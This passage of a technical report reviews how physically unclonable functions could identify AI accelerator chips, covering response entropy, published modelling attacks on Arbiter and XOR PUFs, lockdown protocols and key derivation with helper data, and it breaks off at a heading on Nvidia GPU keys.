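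Shannon entropy is the average surprise on learning the response, while min-entropy is the surprise of the most likely outcome alone. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p. For the five-stage challenge 00110, the observer can guess the response correctly with a probability of about 0.7, so the likely response carries 0.51 bits of surprise and the unlikely one carries 1.74. Shannon entropy is therefore 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits, and min-entropy is 0.51 bits. Shannon entropy is higher because it includes the large surprise when the guess is wrong, but that surprise does not stop a verifier from accepting a decoy when the guess is right.

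The losses in min-entropy and Shannon entropy differ most, in proportion, when the observer's advantage is small. If the best guess is right with probability 1/2 + ε, then for small ε the min-entropy falls by about 2.9ε bits and the Shannon entropy by about 2.9ε² bits. An advantage of three percentage points lowers min-entropy by nearly 0.09 bits and Shannon entropy by less than 0.003 bits.

Min-entropy is the better measure for checking a chip's identity, because a decoy gets one try at each challenge and its chance of success is what matters. Dumoulin and colleagues also suggest that hardware security may call for min-entropy, because it measures the worst case. Their averages slightly overstate the min-entropy, though. An accuracy of 0.5323 corresponds to 0.910 bits, but the table gives 0.9112 because they calculate the entropy for each challenge before averaging.

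The 64 responses in a 64-bit check are not independent of one another once the observer knows the old pair, so the check's remaining min-entropy can't be calculated by multiplying 0.9112 by 64, which would give about 58 bits.

### A second known pair

Suppose that the observer now knows two responses, r₁ and r₂, each written as +1 or −1. The probability that a third response is +1 is

1/2 × [1 + (r₁ arcsin ρ₁₃ + r₂ arcsin ρ₂₃) / (π/2 + r₁r₂ arcsin ρ₁₂)].

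Each ρ is the correlation 2s/n − 1 between two of the three challenges, so ρ₁₃ relates the first known challenge to the one the observer wants to predict. The numerator adds the evidence from the two known pairs. If both pairs favor the same response, the guess becomes more reliable. If they favor opposite responses equally strongly, they cancel out and the guess is no better than chance. The denominator adjusts for how much the evidence from the two pairs overlaps.

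Dumoulin and colleagues prove that the observer's best guess depends only on the known pair whose challenge correlates more strongly, positively or negatively, with the new one. The other pair can change how confident the observer should be but not the guess.

In an example with 64 stages, the observer wants to predict the response to some challenge and knows the responses to two neighbours, one that differs from it only in the first bit and one that differs only in the last. One neighbour usually gives the same response as the target, and the other usually gives the opposite. By the formula, the two clues agree on about 92% of chips, and the prediction is then right 98% of the time. On the remaining 8%, they conflict and the observer can only guess at random. Overall, the prediction is right 94% of the time, exactly as often as with one neighbour, but the observer now knows which predictions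 to trust.

With random challenges, a second pair does raise the average, because the observer has two chances of knowing a challenge that is fairly close to the new one. If the two known challenges are uncorrelated with each other, the results are:

| After two known pairs | 32 stages | 64 stages | 128 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0.5634 | 0.5448 | 0.5317 |
| Min-entropy | 0.8329 | 0.8788 | 0.9127 |
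| Shannon entropy | 0.9815 | 0.9908 | 0.9954 |

At 64 stages, the first known pair raises prediction accuracy by about three percentage points, and the second adds a little over one more. Accuracy with both pairs depends on the correlation between the two known challenges. Dumoulin and colleagues report 0.5413 when the correlation is 0.5 and 0.5472 when it is −0.5.

These two figures apply when the known responses are the same. Challenges with a correlation of 0.5 give matching responses on two-thirds of chips, so the second response partly repeats the first. With a correlation of −0.5, only a third of chips give matching responses, so the observer learns more about this particular chip from a match. Either way, a decoy built from two random pairs would get only about 35 bits right on average in a 64-bit check, which would easily catch it.

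### Why the exact formulas stop at two known pairs

A verifier that checks its chips every week will expose thousands of pairs, but Dumoulin and colleagues see little hope of finding a formula for three or more known pairs. Their method needs the probability that several correlated normal variables are all positive, with one variable for each known pair and one for the unknown response. Three known pairs therefore involve four variables, and they write that no closed formula for this probability is known beyond three.

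In the geometric picture, two cuts enclose a wedge, and its size is an angle. Three cuts enclose a triangle on the surface of a sphere, and its area follows from its three angles. Four cuts enclose a solid region on a higher-dimensional sphere, and there is no comparably simple formula for its volume.

This obstacle rules out an exact formula for the probability, but it doesn't protect the verifier, because an observer can still estimate the probability on a computer. Dumoulin and colleagues leave such estimates to future work.

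With more than two known pairs, guessing from the closest known challenge is also not generally the best strategy, because two weaker clues that agree can outweigh a slightly stronger one that disagrees. The strategy has been suggested for this case, but without proof that it is the best one. With thousands of known pairs, almost all of the clues are weak, but together they can reveal much more than the closest one does alone. The small gains from the first and second pairs are therefore a poor guide to what an observer can do with a long record of checks.

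There is also a more basic reason not to extrapolate from them. The Shannon entropy of all of a circuit's responses together is the entropy of the first, plus that of the second given the first, plus that of the third given the first two, and so on through every challenge. Dumoulin and colleagues can calculate the first three terms exactly. For 64 stages and typical random challenges, these are about 1, 0.995 and 0.991 bits, so three responses together have almost as much entropy as three independent coin flips.

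The later terms can't stay at that level. According to earlier research they cite, the maximum total entropy of such circuits is roughly the square of the number of stages when that number is large. For 64 stages, this suggests at most a few thousand bits of entropy across 1.8 × 10¹⁹ responses. (The 64-byte estimate based on Spenke and colleagues' rule is lower still.) On either estimate, nearly all the responses must be almost completely predictable to someone who has seen enough of the others.

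A verifier might avoid the leak by choosing unrelated challenges. In *On the entropy of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Rioul, Sole and colleagues (2016) found a formula for the total entropy of a loop PUF's responses, again assuming normally distributed delays. The loop PUF is a related design that chains n delay elements and returns one bit per challenge. As Dumoulin and colleagues describe the result, n challenges can produce a full n bits of entropy, but only if they form a Hadamard code, a set in which any two challenges agree in exactly half of their positions. The correlation between any two gaps is then zero, so no response in the set helps an observer predict another.

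But such a set is tiny. A loop PUF with 64 elements would provide 64 perfectly independent bits, enough for one 64-bit check. After that, the verifier has to send challenges whose responses partly depend on those already exposed. Random challenges are practically unlimited, but each response reveals a little about the others from the start.

At some point after the third response, an observer who has recorded an Arbiter PUF's earlier challenge-response pairs can predict new responses noticeably better than chance. The exact formulas cover only one and two known pairs, so they can't locate that point, and Dumoulin and colleagues do not propose a number of pairs that a verifier can safely expose.

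## How many pairs can a verifier safely expose?

A verifier can safely expose very few pairs from a plain Arbiter PUF. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists two studies in which attackers needed about 2,000 pairs to predict more than 90% of a 64-stage circuit's new responses. A verifier that sends 64 challenges a week exposes that many in about seven months. At the 443 challenges per check that Lim calculated, five checks would expose that many. Most of the 10,000-pair table from the earlier example would still be unused, but a decoy could predict responses without a copy of it.

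Some designs and protocols raise the safe limit to hundreds of thousands or millions of pairs. In most cases, though, that limit is based only on known attacks, and a better attack could lower it while the chip is still in use.

### Why small leaks add up

Two random pairs let an observer predict the next response with only about 54% accuracy, but thousands of pairs reveal far more because they all narrow down the same 65 weights. Sets of weights that fit ten known responses can still give different responses to many other challenges, while those that fit thousands must be so similar that they give the same response to nearly every challenge. The weights change only through slow ageing, so a pair from three years ago is about as useful to an observer as one from last week.

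No exact formula gives the leak for more than two known pairs, so Fei and colleagues estimated it by simulation. They simulated over a million chips, grouped the ones that gave identical responses to the observed challenges, and measured how consistently the chips in each group responded to new challenges. An observer can't tell the chips in a group apart, so the more consistent their responses are, the better the observer can predict a new one. Overall, this consistency rose with the number of observed pairs for the Arbiter PUF and the three more complicated designs they tested.

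The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the estimates is less so. Twenty pairs allow about a million response patterns, so grouping a million chips by pattern leaves only one or two in each group, and two chips often give the same response to a new challenge by chance. The method works for a handful of known pairs, but it can't show how many pairs an observer needs to reach 90% accuracy.

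### How much unpredictability there is in total

In *Upper Bounds on The Min-Entropy of RO Sum, Arbiter, Feed-Forward Arbiter*, Delvaux, Gu and Verbauwhede found that an ideal 64-stage Arbiter PUF provides at most about 197 bits of min-entropy, a measure of unpredictability, in total, even if someone collects its responses to all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ challenges.

This bound comes from a single pattern of responses that is relatively likely. Suppose that one of a chip's weights is larger than all the others put together. That weight then decides every race, so all chips with the same dominant weight, pointing in the same direction, give identical responses to every challenge. Such chips are extremely rare, but their probability is at least 2⁻¹⁹⁷. Someone who guessed this pattern for an unknown chip would be right at least that often, so the min-entropy can't exceed 197 bits.

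Nobody could exploit a chance of 2⁻¹⁹⁷ directly. The bound matters because a verifier wants to run many checks. Three 64-bit checks would contain 192 bits of min-entropy if every response were an independent coin flip, so an Arbiter PUF can't keep supplying responses of that quality for years. (This doesn't conflict with the few thousand bits in the previous section, which refer to Shannon entropy. Min-entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy and can be much smaller.)

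The 197-bit bound assumes ideal delays and no noise. Delvaux and colleagues derived a looser bound that also applies to real chips, based on how accurately a model can predict the circuit's responses. By this bound, 1,785 responses to random challenges hold at most 559 bits. The designers of one key generator had assumed that many responses held the full 1,785 bits. Delvaux and colleagues report that the conclusion hardly changes when they use prediction results from the 65-nanometre chips that Katzenbeisser's team tested in 2012.

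They also attribute that team's compression results for the Arbiter PUF mainly to bias rather than to dependence between responses. A compression program isn't given the challenges, so it misses most of the dependence that an observer can use.

### What published models have achieved

Entropy bounds apply to an adversary with unlimited computing power. To find out what real adversaries can do, researchers have fitted models to observed pairs and tested them on new ones. Rührmair and Sölter, in *PUF Modeling Attacks*, summarised the main results in 2014. These are history now, but several come from real chips:

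| Design | Stages | Where the pairs came from | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 64 | custom chip | 6,500 | 99% |
| Arbiter | 64 | FPGA | 6,500 | 99% |
| Arbiter | 128 | simulation | 39,200 | 99.9% |
| XOR, five chains | 64 | custom chip | 78,000 | 99% |
| XOR, five chains | 64 | FPGA | 78,000 | 99% |
| XOR, five chains | 128 | simulation | 500,000 | 99% |
| Lightweight Secure, five chains | 128 | simulation | 1,000,000 | 99% |
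| Feed-forward, eight loops | 128 | simulation | 50,000 | 99% |

Modeling the plain Arbiter PUF on a custom chip took less than a second of computing. Modeling the Lightweight Secure PUF took 267 days, so the number of pairs is not the attacker's only obstacle. Rührmair and Sölter warn that simulated pairs contain no errors, so a model's accuracy can appear to exceed the physical circuit's reliability. But the results from real 64-stage chips are still bad for the verifier, because a decoy with 99% accuracy would return fewer wrong bits than Lim's genuine chips did at 70 °C.

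The figures that Fei and colleagues compiled are more recent. One set comes from their own group and the other from Wisiol and colleagues. Both give the number of pairs needed for more than 90% accuracy:

| Design | Fei's group | Wisiol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 64 stages | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| XOR, two chains | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| XOR, four chains | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| XOR, six chains | 800,000 | 2 million |
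| XOR, seven chains | 2.4 million | 20 million |
| Feed-forward, one loop | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Feed-forward, two loops | 90,000 | 120,000 |

This table isn't comparable line by line with the older one, because 90% is an easier target than 99%. Comparing the two columns is more informative. With seven chains, one group needed about eight times as many pairs as the other, but with four chains the other group needed more. The number of pairs needed evidently depends on the method as well as the circuit, so a verifier can't treat it as a fixed property of the chip.

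Accuracy also tends to rise suddenly. Fei and colleagues report that it usually stays between 50% and 60% in a failed attempt but jumps above 90% in a successful one. A verifier testing its own chips with a known method might therefore see no warning sign until shortly before the method succeeded.

### Designs that try to resist prediction

An XOR PUF sends the same challenge to several Arbiter PUFs, or chains, and returns 1 if an odd number of them return 1. An observer sees only the combined bit. According to Rührmair and Sölter, the effort needed to model the circuit grows exponentially with the number of chains but only polynomially with the number of stages in each chain. Adding chains therefore protects against modeling much more than adding stages does.

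Combining the outputs of several chains makes the response noisier, because an error in any one chain flips the combined bit. Yu, Hiller and colleagues measured this effect in *A Lockdown Technique to Prevent Machine Learning on PUFs for Lightweight Authentication*, using test chips with 64-stage chains. Over a wide temperature range, a single chain's output differed from the expected response about 4% of the time. Combining four outputs raised the error rate to 15%, and combining eight raised it to about 25%. At 50%, a verifier could not tell a genuine chip from a decoy that guesses.

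In 2014, Rührmair and Sölter relayed an estimate that an XOR PUF with eight chains and 512-bit challenges would still be stable but beyond the methods of the time. Yu and colleagues report that a year later, researchers in Bochum modelled an eight-chain circuit with 128 stages using 300,000 pairs and repeated measurements. Sending the same challenge several times shows how noisy its response is, and this noise reveals extra information about the delays. Without that information, the best result for eight chains of only 64 stages took 40 million pairs. The 512-bit estimate may still be right for an observer who sees each challenge once, but it is much less reassuring if the chip's owner can repeat challenges freely. Van Dijk and Jin count XOR PUFs as broken because of attacks that use information from the noise.

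Feed-forward PUFs set a later challenge bit according to which signal is ahead partway along the chain. This makes them harder to model than a plain Arbiter PUF, but Delvaux, Gu and Verbauwhede show that it adds no entropy and that the 197-bit bound also applies to a 64-stage feed-forward circuit.

Researchers proposed the interpose PUF in 2018 to resist both ordinary modelling and attacks that exploit noise. It inserts the output of one XOR PUF into the challenge of another. Van Dijk and Jin, two of its designers, report that the best attacks initially known reached about 75% accuracy with 200,000 pairs. A new approach broke the design in 2020, and three of the original designers, including van Dijk, co-authored that work. Researchers also broke a mixed feed-forward and XOR design in 2024, four years after it appeared.

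The configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several kinds of PUF depending on the challenge, is one of the designs with no published break. Fei and colleagues found that even a single observed pair makes its other responses slightly predictable. This shows that the responses are not independent, but it doesn't justify their conclusion that the design is not secure. Their measure barely distinguishes between XOR PUFs with more than five chains, although the number of pairs needed to model them keeps growing exponentially with the number of chains. A verifier therefore can't use the measure to tell whether an observer would need ten thousand pairs or ten billion to model the tristate PUF.

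Similar claims of resistance exist for PUFs made from newer materials. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists a nanowire PUF from 2025 whose responses no tested model predicted with more than 62% accuracy. Given how long the interpose PUF lasted, one set of tests at publication is weak evidence that a PUF will resist prediction for the years a chip has to stay in a registry. In 2023, van Dijk and Jin wrote that it was still unclear whether a secure, lightweight strong PUF exists. The most recent survey, *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, gives no reason to revise that, since it notes that neural networks can now also predict the responses of XOR, feed-forward and interpose designs.

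### Using each pair once

If the circuit can't resist prediction by itself, the verifier can try to limit what an observer collects. The simplest rule is to use each pair only once, as in the basic check. This requires the verifier to store a table of pairs for every chip, and each table eventually runs out.

Delvaux, Peeters and colleagues reviewed this scheme and 18 others in *A Survey on Lightweight Entity Authentication with Strong PUFs*. They note that the verifier must always start the check, because otherwise anybody could use up the table by requesting checks repeatedly. Their main objection is that the scheme needs a strong PUF that resists modelling, and they knew of no practical silicon design that did.

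Using each pair only once also doesn't stop an attacker from collecting pairs that the verifier never sent. Rührmair and Sölter point out that strong PUFs usually let anyone who holds the chip apply challenges and read the responses, and that most electronic ones produce responses at a rate of a few megahertz. The owner of an AI accelerator could collect 2,000 pairs in a fraction of a second and has the chip for years. With an open interface like this, limiting how many pairs the verifier exposes makes little difference.

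### Capping the pairs ever released

Yu and colleagues designed their lockdown protocol to close the interface. At enrolment, the verifier records a long response to each challenge and splits it into two halves. A later check then has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the challenge together with the first half of the response.
2. The chip measures its own response and compares the first half with what it received. If there are too many differences, it stops.
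3. If the first halves match, the chip returns the second half, and the verifier compares it with its record.

The owner can still send the chip any challenge, but the chip responds only if the challenge comes with the correct first half of the response, which only the verifier has. The total number of pairs an observer can collect is therefore the number of checks multiplied by the number of response bits in each. This includes both halves, since both are sent unencrypted.

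This version still lets the owner replay an old check many times and learn from the noise. In a second version, the chip adds a random number to every challenge, so neither side can force a repeat. The verifier can't predict that number at enrolment, so it must store a model of each chip instead of a table of pairs. The manufacturer gives the verifier access to the individual chains to build this model, then permanently disables that access. The model never runs out of pairs, but anyone who obtains it can impersonate the chip.

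An attack that uses noise can succeed against an XOR PUF with eight chains of 128 stages with 300,000 pairs, so at 2,000 response bits per check, the first version supports fewer than 150 checks. For the second version, Yu and colleagues rely on results from attacks without noise information, and estimate about 10,000 checks for eight chains and a million for ten.

They call this security heuristic, meaning that the cap is safe against the best methods published at the time. They tested it by attacking a harder variant in which each chain receives a different challenge. Their attacks succeeded with 9,000 pairs for four chains and 200,000 for five. The attacks on six chains failed with 16 million pairs, after more than 100 days altogether. That failure can't rule out a method that nobody has tried. Observers can also keep their recordings, so a verifier that learns of a better method can't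 take back the pairs it has already exposed.

Later designers rely on the protocol. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) studies the same variant, in which each chain receives a different challenge. It acknowledges that attacks using noise work better on this variant than on ordinary XOR PUFs, but assumes that a lockdown protocol will block them.

Lockdown has other drawbacks. The verifier must keep a counter for every chip, and the chip needs a comparison circuit that can't be bypassed. Yu and colleagues leave out attacks that measure a particular chip's physical side effects. In *An Attack Resilient PUF-based Authentication Mechanism for Distributed Systems*, Ebrahimabadi, Younis and colleagues (2022) object that controlling the challenges in this way suits only infrequent checks and requires a central server. These limits are a problem for the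 networks of small devices they had in mind, but matter less for a regulator, which would probably run a central server anyway and might check each chip once a week.

Their other concern applies more directly to an international agreement. If several verifiers hold different pairs for the same chip, they can pool them to model it, and so can anyone who breaks into their systems. Ten governments capped at 100,000 pairs each could together hold a million. A treaty would have to set one limit for each chip and make all the verifiers share it.

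### Hashing and hiding

Another approach is to let the chip answer freely but disguise the answers. Gassend's group at MIT proposed this in 2002 and called the devices controlled PUFs. The chip first passes each challenge through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly, so that an observer can't choose closely related challenges for the PUF. It then hashes the PUF's response to hide the raw bits needed to model the PUF.

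A single wrong bit in a response completely changes its hash, so the chip has to correct every error before hashing, which requires extra circuitry and stored data. In their survey, Delvaux and colleagues judge the scheme less efficient than using the PUF to make a secret key, because the verifier's storage still grows with the number of checks. They also consider some of its protection redundant, since the second hash seems to be enough by itself. The scheme's advantage is that the chip contains no single short secret for a thief to extract, but an attack that combined physical access with modelling has defeated controlled Arbiter PUFs.

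Van Dijk and Jin keep only the input hash as a barrier around the PUF. They assume the adversary can see everything the chip computes and has a model that predicts about 75% of the response bits. They prove that a system can still extract secure random strings from the remaining uncertainty. The proof depends on nobody bypassing the hash, which they consider a modest assumption because tampering with the circuit usually takes costly and extensive physical access. But the owner of an AI accelerator has that access and may have the money. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the adversary's model, so it would need recalculating if someone learned to predict a design's responses with 95% accuracy.

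Some protocols hide the challenge instead. One in the survey combines each challenge with a secret value in the chip's memory, so that an observer doesn't know what the PUF received. But anyone who can read or change that memory can model the circuit, so security again depends on a stored secret, which the PUF was supposed to replace. The chip also updates the secret after every challenge, and a single stray message puts it out of sync with the verifier.

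In a scheme by Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, the chip internally reorders the challenge bits in a way that depends on the verifier's identity, the challenge and the PUF. Two verifiers then expect different responses to the same challenge, so a model trained on their pooled pairs gets contradictory information. They report that this prevented modelling in tests with data from FPGA circuits. The defence works only if the adversary can't undo the reordering. They also describe an earlier scheme that deliberately falsified some responses to mislead models, but members of the same group later defeated that scheme.

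The survey reviewed 19 protocols and does not support using most of them in their current form. Many of their compromises come from fitting the protocol onto a radio tag or a sensor with almost no spare circuitry. An AI accelerator has plenty of room for error correction and cryptography, so its designers have much less reason to accept a protocol whose main advantage is avoiding them.

### One supply for the chip's whole life

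Under a cap on exposed pairs, using more bits per check leaves fewer checks. The eight-chain XOR PUF's limit of 150 checks would last less than three years with weekly checks, or about 12 years with monthly ones. The verifier could check more often by asking for fewer bits each time, but then a decoy would be more likely to guess them or the genuine chip would fail more often.

Noise draws on the supply too, because it makes each check longer. Yu and colleagues worked out how many response bits a check needs if it is to reject the genuine chip at most about once in a million times and accept a guessing decoy with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸:

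| PUF | Error rate | Bits per check, both halves | Wrong bits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 7% | 640 | 15% |
| XOR of eight outputs | 26% | 2,560 | 32% |
| XOR of twelve outputs | 33% | 6,144 | 37% |

Combining more outputs makes the circuit harder to model, so the verifier can safely expose more pairs, but each check also exposes more of them. In the eight-output design, 1,000 checks expose about 2.6 million response bits. Yu and colleagues considered this acceptable because they had failed to model a similar circuit using 12 million response bits.

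The last column shows a weakness that the guessing probability does not capture. If the verifier allows 32% of the bits to be wrong, a decoy needs to predict only a little more than 68% of them to pass most of the time. With twelve outputs, about 63% is enough. The usual benchmark of 90% accuracy is therefore far too high for a noisy design, and the verifier should base its cap on the number of pairs at which a model first gets near the threshold. A regulator might need fewer bits if it accepted a weaker standard than 2⁻¹²⁸. Yu and colleagues suggest that a false acceptance rate of one in a billion is more than enough for uses that now depend on human biometrics.

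In the SRAM row, each response bit comes from its own memory cell. If the cells are independent, exposed bits reveal nothing about the others, however much computing power the observer has. The verifier uses 640 fresh cells for each check and never reuses them, so ten checks take 800 bytes of memory and 1,000 checks take 80 kilobytes. The cap therefore depends on the size of the memory, not on the best known modelling method. It also depends on the lockdown circuit, because an owner who could read the cells directly would have every future response.

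A supply of pairs that looked sufficient at enrolment can run out early for several reasons. If a reply is lost on the network, the verifier has still sent the challenge and the first half, so it should count those bits as used. Ageing is harder to plan for, because a verifier that widens its tolerance as responses drift must also compare more bits in each check. Bringing an Arbiter PUF back to a trusted laboratory to record more pairs would refill the verifier's table, but the new responses would depend on the same delays as the old ones, so everything observers had learned would still apply.

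None of these figures is a limit for an AI accelerator, because they come from simulations, FPGAs and small test chips. Yu and colleagues made theirs for radio tags, with 0.18-micrometre features. To set a cap for an accelerator, a verifier would first have to measure how noisy the PUF is beside a working processor, since that determines how many bits each check needs. For an XOR PUF, the verifier would then have to set the cap well below the smallest number of pairs that any known attack needs, and accept the risk that someone finds a better attack while the chip is still in use.

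## Does turning the PUF into a secret key avoid the problem?

Deriving a secret key from the PUF removes the limit on exposed challenge-response pairs, because the responses stay inside the chip. An observer sees only digital signatures, so a verifier can check the chip any number of times. Identifying the chip then depends on the assumptions that the responses are unpredictable enough to protect a key, that the cryptography is sound, and that the key stays inside the chip.

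Data-centre GPUs already identify themselves with secret keys in their fuses. A PUF would have to improve on those keys to be worth adding.

### From memory cells to a signature

The usual starting point is a weak PUF, such as the start-up state of SRAM, the fast memory built into most chips. As Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi explain, an SRAM cell can hold a 0 or a 1, and tiny mismatches between its transistors push it towards one value when the power comes on. The cell's address is the challenge, and its start-up value is the response.

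Some cells are almost evenly balanced and don't always start with the same value. A verifier comparing raw responses can tolerate a few wrong bits, but a key with one wrong bit produces invalid signatures. At the 7% error rate that Yu and colleagues used for SRAM, a 256-bit key read directly from the cells would contain about 18 wrong bits.

The chip therefore stores some helper data, which lets it correct the errors later. Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, use a simple version of this method. At enrolment, the chip does the following:

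1. It generates a random seed and repeats each bit of the seed several times.
2. It reads the PUF and compares the response with the repeated seed, writing 0 where the two bits match and 1 where they differ. The result is the helper data.
3. It derives a key pair from the seed and sends the public key to the verifier.

The chip keeps the helper data but not the seed. At each later start-up, it reads the PUF again, combines the new response with the helper data in the same way, and takes a majority vote within each group of repeated bits. This recovers the seed, from which the chip derives the same key pair as before. Here is a toy example with two seed bits, five repeats and one noisy response bit in each group:

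| | First seed bit | Second seed bit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated seed | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Response at enrolment | 1 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Helper data | 0 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Response at a later start-up | 1 0 **0** 1 0 | 0 1 **0** 0 1 |
| Later response combined with helper data | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 |

Five repeats would be too few for a PUF with a 7% error rate. If errors are independent, each majority vote would fail about 0.3% of the time, and a 256-bit seed would be wrong at more than half of all start-ups. With 13 repeats, it would be wrong at about one in 400 start-ups. More complex error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with fewer response bits.

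### Why signatures don't use up a supply

Once the chip has its key, it proves its identity by signing a new random number, as any chip with a secret key does. Observers can learn to predict an Arbiter PUF's responses from earlier ones, but they can't feasibly learn to forge signatures this way, because good signature schemes are designed to prevent forgery even by someone who has seen a great many signatures. A verifier could check a chip every minute for ten years, collecting over five million signatures, and the next one would be as hard to forge as the first.

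The verifier also has much less to store and protect. Sisinni and colleagues use Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. A stolen list of public keys, unlike a stolen table of challenge-response pairs, doesn't let anyone impersonate a chip. Ten governments could each hold the full list and check the same chip without agreeing on a shared limit. They would still have to protect the list from tampering, because someone who replaced a chip's public key with a decoy's could make the decoy pass.

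In exchange, the verifier has to rely on attackers having limited computing power, because with unlimited computing power they could work out the private key from the public key alone. No practical way of doing this to Ed25519 is publicly known, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. Such a break would affect every chip that uses the scheme, whereas a model of one Arbiter PUF lets a forger imitate only the chip containing it.

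Replacing a broken scheme may be difficult once the chips are in use. Sisinni and colleagues built the algorithms into their system's permanent start-up code, so their prototype cannot switch to new ones. They suggest adding a signed policy file that lists which algorithms the start-up code should accept. Ansari relays a similar warning that, for confidential-computing hardware in general, the failure of a built-in algorithm can mean replacing the chip.

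Implementation mistakes can also undo the protection. In some signature schemes, poor random numbers let an observer calculate the private key from a few signatures. Ed25519 avoids this problem because signing needs no new random number.

### How much secrecy the helper data leaves

The chip may keep its helper data in ordinary memory, where the owner can read it, so designers should assume it is public. In the toy example, the first group's helper data is 01001. An observer who reads it can narrow the 32 possible responses to two, 10110 if the seed bit was 1 and 01001 if it was 0. If the PUF's bits are independent and fair, those two are equally likely, so the observer still knows nothing about the seed bit.

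Suppose instead that every cell has a 60% chance of starting as a 1. The response with three 1s is then more likely than the one with two, so the observer can guess this seed bit with 60% accuracy. Other helper data reveals more, and on average the observer guesses correctly 68% of the time. A 256-bit seed would have only about 141 bits of min-entropy.

With 13 repeats instead of five, the average accuracy rises to 77% and the min-entropy falls to about 96 bits. Extra repetition makes the seed more reliable, but also easier to guess when the cells are biased. Ed25519 is designed for about 128 bits of security, so a seed with 96 bits of min-entropy would be its weakest part. A designer could use a longer seed, correct the bias before making the helper data, or choose a more efficient code.

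A fuzzy extractor is a general method for turning noisy, uneven responses into a stable key that is close to uniformly random. Its guarantee holds only if the responses have enough min-entropy to cover both the key and whatever the helper data reveals. Delvaux and colleagues explain that min-entropy can't be measured directly because it depends on how often the most common response pattern occurs. For a pattern hundreds of bits long, measuring that frequency would require making and reading an impossible number of chips.

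Keeping an Arbiter PUF's responses inside the chip hides them from observers but doesn't make them independent. One key generator's designers assumed 1,785 independent bits from an Arbiter PUF. According to Delvaux and colleagues, the limit was 559 bits, which also had to cover the losses to helper data, so the generator fell short of its intended 128-bit security.

SRAM is a safer source because it has a separate cell for each bit and its responses did not compress in the 2012 tests. But Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi note that neighbouring cells can affect one another and that ageing can reduce entropy as well as reliability. A designer therefore needs measurements from many chips and a sound physical explanation of why the cells behave independently.

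### A worked design from Turin

Sisinni and colleagues built a complete system of this kind on an FPGA, with a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Their PUF compares the speeds of ring oscillators instead of reading SRAM cells. During enrolment, the chip finds which comparisons are unstable and records that they should be skipped.

At every start-up, code that nobody can alter reads the PUF, rebuilds the seed and derives the device's root key. If this key doesn't match the manufacturer's certificate, the device stops. Otherwise, the code computes a hash of the next piece of software, which acts as a fingerprint of it, and combines it with the seed:

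device secret = Hash(seed, Hash(software)).

The chip makes a second key pair from this secret, and the root key signs a certificate for it. Any change to the software produces a different key pair, so a verifier can check which device is replying and what software it loaded. The start-up code then erases the seed and root key from memory and blocks access to the PUF until the next restart. This layered method follows an industry standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine).

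The main measurements were:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Bits that changed when the same PUF repeated a reading | 0–2% |
| The same, after skipping the least reliable 10% of comparisons | 0–0.2% |
| Bits that differed between two PUFs | 49.2–49.5% |
| Attempts to rebuild a 512-bit key | one million, all successful |
| Time to enrol the PUF | about 29 minutes |
| Increase in start-up time | less than 1% |
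| Time to make a further key pair and its certificate after start-up | 60 milliseconds |

Enrolment takes 30 minutes per chip, but the chip does nearly all the work itself, so a factory could enrol many at once. A factory enrolling 1,000 at a time would need about three weeks for a million chips. Once a chip is enrolled, using its PUF takes almost no time.

The figures for reliability and uniqueness come from ten copies of the PUF on a single FPGA, so they are weak evidence about differences between separately manufactured chips. Sisinni and colleagues also cite tests of a similar PUF on three boards, at 10–50 °C and at voltages within 5% of normal, but a busy data-centre GPU can get much hotter than 50 °C. However, reading the PUF only at start-up, before the chip's main processors begin work, should avoid some of the errors that Katzenbeisser and colleagues found near a busy processor core.

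The team tried to start the system with altered software, replay old enrolment messages, tamper with the helper data and read the keys from untrusted programs. All of these attacks failed. The tests covered only a sample of possible attacks, though, and the team does not claim that the error-correction method resists physical leakage. The team assumes that an attacker may see the helper data but never the PUF's responses or the intermediate values from which the chip rebuilds the seed.

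### When the key stops working

If the PUF's responses drift too far for the error correction, the device can't rebuild its key and won't start. Sisinni and colleagues regard this as a safety feature, because the device can never change identity unnoticed. But a verifier couldn't tell an aged chip from one that had been tampered with, and the owner of a diverted chip could claim that its PUF had worn out.

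To tell these cases apart, Sisinni and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer sign the helper data so that a device can detect changes to it. They also suggest enrolling each chip at several temperatures and voltages, and refreshing its helper data as it ages, with the verifier's approval.

Their prototype keeps the helper data and certificate on a removable memory card. If someone deletes them, the device returns to its enrolment mode at the next restart. This is convenient for repairing a sensor, but it would let the owner of an AI chip erase its registered identity without touching the silicon. An accelerator would need a safer arrangement. The verifier could keep a copy of the helper data, which doesn't have to be secret, and the chip could be designed to do no useful work until that copy is restored.

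The same design lets a manufacturer renew a device's identity remotely. The chip picks a new random seed, makes new helper data, and uses its current certificate to request a new one. Certificates expire, so chips that stay in service for many years need a way to do this. Sisinni and colleagues describe a dispute in Germany in 2022, when manufacturers said gateways to the national health data network needed replacing because their five-year certificates were expiring. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, showed that a software patch could avoid the replacement, which would have cost the health system about €400 million.

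Replacing a leaked seed would be a poor remedy, because the same PUF response protects the new one. A registry would also have to link the new public key to the same chip, or that chip could end up with two entries.

### The keys in Nvidia's GPUs

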